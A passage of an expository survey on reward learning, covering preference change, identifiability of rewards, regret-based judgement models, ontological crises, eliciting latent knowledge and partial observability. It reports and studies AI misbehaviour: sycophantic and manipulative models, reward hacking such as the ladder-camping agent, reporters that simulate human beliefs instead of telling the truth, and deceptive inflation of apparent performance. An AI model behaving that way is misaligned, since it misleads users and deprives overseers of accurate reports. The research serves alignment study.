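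One might defend the moment-by-moment rule by saying that if the original Bob really dreads becoming a believer, he should replace his −100 with a penalty large enough to outweigh the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own numbers, and the two could go on like this without end. The rule also requires that a point for one version of Bob be worth the same as a point for the other, which philosophers dispute.

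A harder problem is that the right answer may depend on facts missing from the ratings. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has energy. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the system to convert Bob. A rule can't treat the two cases differently if it uses only the ratings and how they change.

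Carroll and colleagues consider five other rules, and each has a cost.

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help people beyond the changes they would have made anyway, and it would still push Derek into poetry |
| Use preferences at each moment, but don't let the system alter how they develop | This rules out helpful influence too, and may leave only doing nothing |
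| Consider only the next step | The system is less capable, and may choose clickbait because its costs come later |
| Always use one chosen set of preferences | Someone must choose the set, and satisfying it may still change the person |
| Act only if every version of the person finds the policy at least as good as doing nothing | When the versions disagree strongly, as with Bob, only doing nothing is allowed |

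These are small constructed examples, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer already knows the person's preferences in every state of mind. They point out that the rules conflict even when the designer knows this, so better learning methods alone won't remove the need to choose between them.

Current training methods already favor people's preferences at a particular time, though developers usually leave this choice unstated. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender on clicks comes closest to using preferences at each moment. Training against a reward model that developers fitted once, at the start, is more like using initial preferences. When people rate a chatbot's finished replies, they judge after reading, which is more like using final preferences. A reply can then earn a good rating by flattering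 or misleading the reader.

There is some evidence that this happens. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The company later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In a study published the same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Both cases concern approval of particular replies, so they are weaker evidence that AI systems cause lasting changes in what people want.

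## What must be assumed before a reward can be learned

A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply may enjoy flattery, or may want honest advice and mistake the flattery for it. The rating is the same either way, so a system that learns from ratings needs some idea of both what users want and how they choose their ratings.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour reveals when a system has to learn both. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns the person's wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's policy is then

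π = p(R)

and a system that observes π has to work out p and R.

Suppose a programmer skips an hour of testing every Friday and, as a result, spends eight hours on repairs on Saturday. At least four explanations predict this behaviour.

| Reward for testing | Reward for skipping | How the programmer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −8 | Picks the higher reward, but ignores any cost that comes after today |
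| 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward |
| 0 | −1 | Picks the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Skips testing, whatever the rewards are |

Most people would accept the explanation with the eight-hour cost, and an assistant that accepted it would offer to run the tests. An assistant that thought the programmer was rational and liked skipping tests would not offer. We can't tell from behaviour whether a person is maximising R or minimising −R, because both lead to the same choices.

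Observing more of a person's behaviour doesn't help a system identify their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, and any reward function still fits, since a planner that ignores the reward function can produce the same behaviour. They apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the system follows, some reward function that fits the data makes it lose at least half of the most that any policy could lose. For example, suppose one of two actions is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and the system doesn't know which. Choosing wrongly loses 2 points compared with choosing correctly. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever action is better, and any other rule loses more in one of the two cases.

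### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's true planner and reward function has a million bits. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, so a program for the policy needs only a short extra instruction, say 100 bits. Another 100 bits can turn the policy into a bad explanation, such as "the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly this and always takes the highest reward". The bad explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so the true one can be simpler by at most 200 bits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation of the same policy, and also adds very little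 to the program's length.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the bad ones. Their main reason is that an acceptable explanation has to identify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The behaviour includes this effect, but someone has to add that it is a bias and that paying more for better chocolate isn't. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

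Critics reply that an explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people's actions really come from goals and planning, the shortest program may be one that contains those goals. They add that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people accept. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and propose laws that do nothing, and this theory would fit every observation and take little extra space.

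The reply weakens the case that simplicity favours the wrong reward, but it doesn't show that simplicity reliably favours the right one. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a 10-bit advantage makes the true explanation about 1,000 times as likely as its rival. But the size of the advantage, and even which explanation has it, can depend on the programming language. The comparison with physics is also limited, because physicists can test their laws by their predictions, whereas all four explanations of the programmer predict the same behaviour, and an assistant needs to know which one is true. A brain may also have no single part that corresponds to a reward function. The shortest program would then have many parts, and somebody would still have to decide which express the person's goals and which an assistant should correct.

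Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the explanation that the person is indifferent to all rewards. A designer could ban the known bad explanations, but new ones are easy to make, such as one that treats the person as indifferent in half of all situations and as a reward maximiser in the rest.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision may help more. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and reason from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from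 Bob's manner, provided the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out which neural activity represents the cards.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about a person's goals or rationality that observation can't establish, which they call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people presumably share such assumptions.

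The logistic formula that current methods use for choices between clips assumes that a clip with a higher total reward is more likely to be chosen. Reversing both this assumption and the sign of every reward would give the same probabilities, so the designer's assumption, not the data, rules out the negated reward. The assumption is reasonable for most choices, but it treats mistakes as random. The programmer makes the same mistake every Friday, so a learner using this formula would conclude that the programmer dislikes testing.

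### Rewards that fit the same data

Knowing exactly how people choose is not always enough to determine their reward function. Researchers call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would fit even unlimited data equally well.

Reward shaping shows how different two such functions can look. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to each reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential Φ. Over a history, the additions come to

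[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, everything in between has cancelled, and the new return is

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ^T shrinks towards 0. If it does end, the designer gives the final state a potential of 0. In both cases G′ = G − Φ(s₀), and the agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. The same reasoning applies from any later state, so the best action there is still the best.

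Suppose a coding agent gets 0 for half-finishing a repair and 10 for completing it, with γ = 0.9. The full repair has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and giving up at once has a return of 0. If the starting state has a potential of 4 and the half-finished repair has a potential of 20, the rewards become 0 + 18 − 4 = 14 for half-finishing and 10 − 20 = −10 for completing. The return is now 14 − 9 = 5 for the full repair and −4 for giving up, so the repair is still better by 9. Someone who read only the new rewards might think that the user likes half-finished repairs and dislikes finished ones.

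In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains ambiguous about the reward for each common kind of data. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, including how often people make mistakes.

| Data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
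| The actions of a person who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potentials, and how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| Choices between clips of any length, with logistic mistakes | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Choices between complete histories, with logistic mistakes | Potentials that are equal in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
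| Choices between clips, without mistakes | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which ones are zero |
| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | The scale of the rewards, potentials that are equal in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

Mistakes make choices more informative because people pick the worse of two clips more often when the clips are close in value, so the error rate indicates the size of the gap. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why the gap matters. A safe action gives 0, and a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worthwhile only if the win is more than 10. A person who never makes mistakes ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above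 losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so these rankings don't reveal whether the risk is worthwhile.

If mistakes are logistic, the person would wrongly pick the safe result over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons when the win is worth 9, and once in 60,000 when it is worth 11. Unlimited data would reveal the difference, but no real project collects enough answers to one question to detect it. The two rates would also be easy to confuse if people's mistakes followed a slightly different formula. Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the precise form of the noise.

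Knox and colleagues note that designers usually show people two clips of equal length. Adding a constant to every step's reward then changes both totals by the same amount, so people's choices can't be used to tell whether each step is worth −1 or +1. The difference matters when the agent controls how long the task lasts, and Knox and colleagues report that learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically in such tasks unless they corrected for it. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable theoretical result for clips allows comparisons of different lengths, which would make the constant detectable.

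Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour where the agent will work. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most of these kinds of data if the agent finds an optimal policy and its environment doesn't change. Data from choices made without mistakes are an exception, as the gamble shows.

A change of environment can make a harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose a risky edit works half the time, and an expert who values success at 10 and failure at 0 prefers it to a safe edit worth 4. Valuing success at 0 and failure at 10 would give the risky edit the same average of 5, so demonstrations in this environment are consistent with both sets of values. If better tools raise the success rate to 90%, the risky edit is worth 9 under the expert's values and 1 under the reversed values. An agent that learned the reversed values would now choose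 the safe edit. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the results of an action change, a reward learned from such data can give that action any average reward. The theorem applies when the reward depends on the result of an action as well as on the action itself.

### What people judge in a clip

All the entries in the table that involve clips or histories assume that people compare total reward, but people may be judging something else, especially if a clip stops before the task is finished. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends with a car speeding towards a wall, and another in which a car scrapes the wall but escapes a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

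Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use another model, in which people add the reward they expect after the clip to the reward within it. If V\*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s onward, and nothing depends on chance, the three quantities for a clip from s₀ to s_T are:

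- summed reward: Σ r
- reward plus expected future value: Σ r + V\*(s_T)
- regret: V\*(s₀) − [Σ r + V\*(s_T)]

A coding agent that loses 1 point per step until it finishes shows how they differ. Each clip below lasts two steps.

| Steps left at the start and end of the clip | Summed reward | Reward plus future value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 8 | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| 6, then 8 | −2 | −10 | 4 |
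| 3, then 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

A person who judges by summed reward is indifferent among the three clips. One who also counts future reward prefers the agent that is nearly finished. One who judges by regret rejects only the agent that went backwards.

When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues define regret by what the agent could expect when it acted. A sound decision then has no regret even if it turns out badly, and buying a winning lottery ticket still counts as a mistake if the ticket was a poor bet.

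Knox and colleagues tested the models on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who compared clips of an agent making deliveries on a grid of roads. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to policies that served people's preferences better. This is good evidence against summed reward, at least for short clips of simple tasks. It is weaker evidence for regret in particular, because nothing in the delivery task depended on chance, so the choices can't show whether people overlook bad luck. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which the researchers expect to be less true where the judges have little expertise. This seriously limits the model's use for training systems on work that their judges couldn't do themselves.

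Summed reward remains the usual choice partly because it is simpler to fit. To compute regret, a learner has to know the best policy for each reward function it considers. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) note that the alternatives tend to have their own restrictions. Some require training the policy and the reward model together, one estimates future value from a fixed set of policies, and another doesn't learn a reward function.

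### Mistaking means for ends

If people judge by one quantity and the learner assumes they judge by another, the learner attributes the difference to the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then mistakes each action's advantage for its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others, so an agent that maximises it behaves correctly. The shaping proof leads to the same conclusion, since the average advantage is the true reward with V\* added as a potential. Marklund and colleagues report that errors in the learned advantage can make the agent behave incorrectly, and that agents trained on approximations did badly in several tasks.

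Marklund and colleagues study what happens when people include expected future value in their judgements. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she values vegetables for their own sake will keep cooking them, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

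The harm can be much greater than an unwelcome dinner. The main example is the three-state waypoint world described earlier, with rewards of 0 in the common state, −1 at the waypoint and M at the goal. In the common state and at the waypoint, the system can stay or move. Moving from the common state reaches the waypoint with probability ε and otherwise leaves the system there. Moving from the waypoint leads to the goal, and from the goal the system always returns to the common state.

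Let M be 103 and ε be 0.01. A system that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the waypoint and one at the goal. It earns 0 − 1 + 103 = 102 points in 102 steps, an average of 1 per step. A system that stops at the waypoint earns −1 per step forever, the lowest possible average.

We can find the value of each state by setting the common state's value to 0. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 103, but the step takes time in which the system could have earned its average of 1, so the goal's value is 102. The waypoint's value is its reward minus the average plus the goal's value, or −1 − 1 + 102 = 100. The waypoint therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but a value almost as high as the goal's.

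Suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value.

| | Common state | Waypoint | Goal | Average if the system always moves | Average if it stops at the waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 103 | 1 | −1 |
| Value | 0 | 100 | 102 | 1.98 | 100 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 2.03 | 102.97 | 1.03 | 2.03 |

The learned reward is still about 50 times higher at the goal than at the waypoint. But the system can collect 2.03 at every step by stopping at the waypoint, while it needs 100 steps to get back to the goal after each visit. The system therefore stops at the waypoint, and its true average falls from 1 to −1. In this world, any mixture with more than about 2% value has the same effect.

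Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value β, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For a share of 3%, that puts M above 10,000, but the example shows that much smaller rewards can be enough.

A learner could end up with such a reward if people compare single steps from the same state and take future value into account, while the learner assumes that they compare reward alone and that reward depends only on the state. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The share of value is then 100%, and with ε at 0.01 the system stops at the waypoint whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

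The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a world is vulnerable if the agent can't often return to its most rewarding states and can stay in states that have a high value but a low reward. In the three-state world, if a move from the common state succeeded half the time instead of once in 100 tries, the learned reward would have to contain about 58% value before stopping at the waypoint became the better policy. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward learned from real people is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

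Something similar happened in practice in a 2018 study, in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, while staying on the ladder kept earning the learned reward. This fits the theory well, though a single game is little evidence of how common the problem is.

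### Data and assumptions that would help

People could judge complete histories instead of clips. If two histories start in the same state and run until the task is over, there is no future left to value. In a deterministic environment, all three models then rank them the same way, so a learner that assumes summed reward can't mistake a means for an end. These comparisons don't identify the potentials, but potentials don't affect which policies are best. Short clips can identify them, but only if people really judge by summed reward. If people also think about what comes next, the learned reward will include their expectations. But complete histories take much longer to judge, and one verdict on a thousand steps gives little indication of which steps mattered.

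Other ambiguities call for other data, and each remedy needs an assumption of its own.

| What is unclear | What would help | What the designer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something is a means or an end | Offering it without its usual benefit, or offering the benefit without it | The person believes the offer |
| A constant added to every step | Clips of different lengths | The person takes the length into account |
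| The size of the gaps between rewards | Choices between lotteries | The person ranks lotteries by expected return |
| How reward is divided among the results of an action | Choices between the results, or demonstrations where the odds are different | The person knows the odds |
| Rewards in situations the agent never reached | Simulations of those situations | The designer has thought of them |
| Which quantity people judge | Clips that start in different states | People judge in the same way from one clip to the next |

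Designers could also change how people judge. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training or question design can influence which they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues this idea to make people's answers fit the model the learner assumes. This could remove a mismatch without a more complicated learner. But the designer then decides what people should attend to, and has to check that they follow the instructions when the task is hard.

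A learner can't determine from any of this which choices were mistakes. Suppose the programmer says on Sunday that they wish they had run the tests. Skipping them may have been a mistake, as most people would assume, or the programmer may like both skipping tests and complaining. To conclude that it was a mistake, the assistant has to assume that the remark is a better guide to what the programmer wants than the behaviour is, and it can't test that assumption by watching more weekends.

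## When concepts change or facts are hidden

An assistant can learn from the programmer's regret on Sunday only if it can connect the word "tests" with something in its own model of the world and the programmer knows what happened on Friday. Most theory of reward learning assumes both. But a capable agent may revise its model until it no longer contains a concept its designer relied on, and a reviewer may see only a log of the agent's actions.

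### Carrying a utility function to a new model

If a designer writes a utility function over the states of a model they understand, and the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the utility function assigns no numbers to the new states. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. An agent that maximises a received signal never faces this crisis, since its possible inputs stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate it.

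His own method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. A map φ turns every state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U₀(s′), summed over old states s′

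To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones and tries to make each model a good substitute for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. He therefore looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

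where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow the first. It is 0 when the two are the same.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the right-hand one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of a simple search was roughly this:

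| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect, but the translation is far from exact. In the new model, moving right from cell 2 takes the agent to cell 3. Predicting the same move by translating into the old model and back gives a 28% chance of cell 3 and a 72% chance of cell 4.

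The method can also give arbitrary answers. The search found several local optima, so the result may depend on where it starts. More basically, the same utility function can express different aims. A designer who wanted the agent three steps from the left-hand wall, perhaps to reach a charger, would also have given old cell 4 a utility of 1. In the new model, this designer wants the agent in cell 4, but the method sends it to cell 5. De Blanc mentions standing one step from the end as a less plausible answer, but nothing in either model makes it less plausible for this designer.

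Facts that never affect an observation pose a harder problem. Suppose the designer wants a coin to be heads, but the coin is in a sealed box and no action can open the box or turn the coin. Each model has two coin states that behave identically. Matching heads with heads gives a perfect score of 0, but so does matching heads with tails, which reverses the designer's preference. The names of the states can't be used to choose between the two matchings, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models.

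He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped it would prompt others to look for something better.

### The diamond maximiser

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, which seems free of vagueness. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's first theory of physics treats carbon atoms as basic objects, and the programmer writes a utility function that counts the carbon atoms with those four bonds. The agent then learns that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Carbon atoms are no longer among the basic objects, so the count is 0 in every future the new theory allows.

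The agent might keep working. Suppose it still gives the old theory a probability of 1%. One plan would make 1,000 diamonds if the new theory is true and none otherwise. Another would make one diamond if the old theory is true and none otherwise. The first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second has 0.01, so the agent chooses the second and acts on a theory it considers almost certainly false.

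A chemist would repair the definition by counting atoms with six protons. That is easy for someone who understands both theories, but much harder if the new model is an opaque neural network. Hibbard's proposal faces the same difficulty.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

A person's concepts can fail to match the world too, and an AI system that tries to serve the person inherits the mismatch. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, sets this out for an idealised person who has a causal model with variables X and chooses the action *a* that maximises

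E[u(X) | do(*a*)]

where do(*a*) means that the person brings *a* about. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent in this sense.

Wentworth points out that two plausible claims about such values are hard to combine. The first is that people want the things themselves, not just a belief that they have them. Someone who hopes a missing friend is living happily wants the friend to be happy, even if they will never find out. The second is that the things people want are defined within their own models, which may be wrong. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an assistant should do. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what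 it means for them to correspond.

The coding agent could run into this with photos. The user asks it to free up space but keep the original of every photo. The storage system divides files into blocks and shares identical blocks between copies, so nothing on the disk makes one copy the original. The user may want to be able to see the picture, or may need proof of when they took it. They never had to choose between these, because they thought of the original as a single object that served both purposes.

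Asking people for more judgements does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a mass killing, but it rarely appears in the pictures. The person gives a low rank to the worlds where they notice it, and the AI learns to prefer killings that people don't notice. If the AI asks for a ranking of its actions instead, the person has to predict what each action would do, and may not have the concepts to describe it. For example, a premodern thinker would have struggled to rank plans for genetic engineering.

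Watching what people do has another limit besides the difficulty of telling mistakes from preferences. People's choices depend only on their estimates of variables that those choices might affect, so they can't show how much people value the happiness of strangers they can never affect.

An assistant that reasons with the person's model will make the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the person's values may be undefined in it. Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts should carry over. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so a very different mind would probably notice the pattern too. This is a reason to expect a match for "file" or "password", but a weaker reason to expect one for "original", which helps the user predict very little about the disk.

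### Evaluating events without a fixed set of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020), AI safety researcher Abram Demski traces part of the trouble to the standard definition of utility, which he calls reductive utility. Under this definition, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and the utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate. If someone values beauty, their utility function then has to include a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and a new theory of physics changes the objects to which the function applies.

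Demski prefers a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It starts from events, which are simply things the agent can think about, such as "the program works". There need not be any complete worlds underneath, since every event may allow some further detail. The agent gives each event a probability P and a value U directly. For two events A and B that can't both happen, the numbers must satisfy

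U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The designer of a coding agent could then assign a value to "the program works" without defining it in terms of electrical charges on a disk, and the value would still apply if physicists replaced their current theories.

What the framework says about a new distinction is more limited. Suppose "the program works" has a probability of 0.8 and a value of 10. The agent then learns that some working programs leak passwords, and splits the event into "works and is safe", with probability 0.72, and "works but leaks", with probability 0.08. The rule requires

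0.9 × U(safe) + 0.1 × U(leaks) = 10

Values of 10 and 10 satisfy this, and so do 15 and −35. After learning about leaks, the user might instead say that a safe program is worth 10 and a leaking one −35. In that case, the value of "works" was wrong all along and should fall to 5.5. The rule detects inconsistent numbers but doesn't determine which number to change.

Demski's other argument concerns goals that no computer can evaluate on complete worlds. One example is an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that checks the days one by one would never finish if the agent never presses. But the agent can still update its expected value each day. Say it begins with a probability of one half that it will never press, one quarter that it will press on the first day, one eighth on the second, and so on. The expected value is 0 at the start, about −3.3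 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing raises it to 10, so an agent that reasons this way presses the button at once.

In a critical review published with Demski's essay, the reviewer agrees that the problem of changing concepts is real but finds that the essay only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how observations change their values, and then prove something useful about the result. The reviewer also doubts that designers need goals no computer can evaluate, and points to a rival theory that handles changing concepts and keeps a utility function, though that theory has serious caveats of its own.

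Demski's preferred version goes further by letting the agent revise its expectations however it likes, provided nobody can easily exploit them with a series of bets. He concedes that when delay has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it. His proposal also does not help solve the pointers problem for an assistant. The user and the agent each have their own event called "the program works", and someone still has to establish that the two match.

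### A reporter for hidden knowledge

Even a system that has the right concept may not report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge, in a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

In ARC's example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and forecasts what the vault's camera will record. The owner chooses plans whose forecasts look good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, and a plan that allows this would still have a good forecast. To predict the camera's view accurately, the predictor probably has to represent the theft and the screen somewhere in its internal state. ARC proposes training a second part, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such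 as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

The owner can train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, a direct translator, gives the answer that the predictor's internal state supports. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
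|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| The camera records the theft | No | No |
| The thief hides the theft with a screen | No | Yes |

The reporters agree in the first two rows, where people can supply correct labels, but differ in the third, where the owner most needs help.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If people wrongly label 1% of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator disagrees with 100 labels and a perfect human simulator disagrees with none, so training favours the simulator. The owner can give the labellers better instruments and more time, but the reporter can then learn to simulate those better-equipped labellers, and it would still answer "yes" when a thief is clever enough to fool them.

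A designer could also penalise complicated or slow reporters, in the hope that simulating a person takes more computation than reading off a fact. ARC replies that direct translation takes computation too, because the reporter has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. The amount needed may grow as the predictor becomes more sophisticated and its concepts move further from ours, while simulating a person takes about the same amount as before. ARC tests each proposal by looking for any consistent scenario in which it fails, and found one for every proposal in its report. In early 2022, it offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 entries. It rewarded many of them, but none was a complete solution.

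This standard is deliberately strict, and a method that fails in some imaginable case might still work on the networks developers actually train. In another respect, ARC asks for less than Wentworth does, because it wants correct answers only where the truth is clear by people's own standards. The reporter doesn't have to give a correct answer about whether a diamond is the same diamond after someone has replaced half its atoms.

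### What experiments have found

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a language model's knowledge without labels. They searched its internal activations for a direction that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Classifying statements by this direction was often more accurate than using the model's own answers, and it stayed accurate when they prompted the model to answer wrongly.

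The following year, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues showed why this could mislead. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method found her opinion instead of the truth. Her opinions of a statement and its negation are also opposites, so they pass the consistency test just as facts do. This is a small version of the human simulator, and it suggests that ARC's worry applies to real systems too.

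Labels for easy cases seem to help. In December 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They fitted simple linear probes to the models' activations on questions without Bob. When Bob was present, the best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. So the models still carried the right answer in a form that a probe could read. But the researchers had added the errors through brief extra training, and a model that learned over its whole training to say what people believe may not keep the truth so accessible.

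Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built a closer analogue of the vault in 2023. In their datasets, several measurements indicate whether something happened, and in some examples all of them are falsified. Their detectors outperformed simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of the best possible performance.

Later work produced something more like ARC's reporter. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These models could recover information that the other model had gained from extra training and that appeared nowhere in the text, although they had never been trained on models altered this way. The researchers could check the results because they knew the right answers. An owner who can't see behind the screen couldn't do this,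 and a convincing answer would look the same from either kind of reporter.

### Two failures when the evaluator sees only part

A reward model faces the same risk as ARC's reporter, because people judge what they believe happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what an agent learns when the people comparing its behaviour see only part of it.

Let G(*h*) be the true return of a history *h*. The evaluator sees observations O(*h*), forms a belief about which histories could have produced them, and chooses between observations by the expected return under this belief, with logistic mistakes. The learner wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited data, and if each state always produces the same observation, it then learns the following return, apart from a constant:

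G_obs(*h*) = E[G(*h*′) | the evaluator's belief after seeing O(*h*)]

Lang and colleagues call the amount by which G_obs exceeds the true return G the overestimation error E⁺, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error E⁻. Compared with the best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the average E⁺ and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average E⁻ but lowers the true return in doing so. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting proving to their adviser how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

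Their main theorem says that if the learned policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look optimal to the evaluator, then the learned policy must show at least one of these failures. Averaged over a policy's histories, apparent return minus true return equals E⁺ − E⁻. The learned policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

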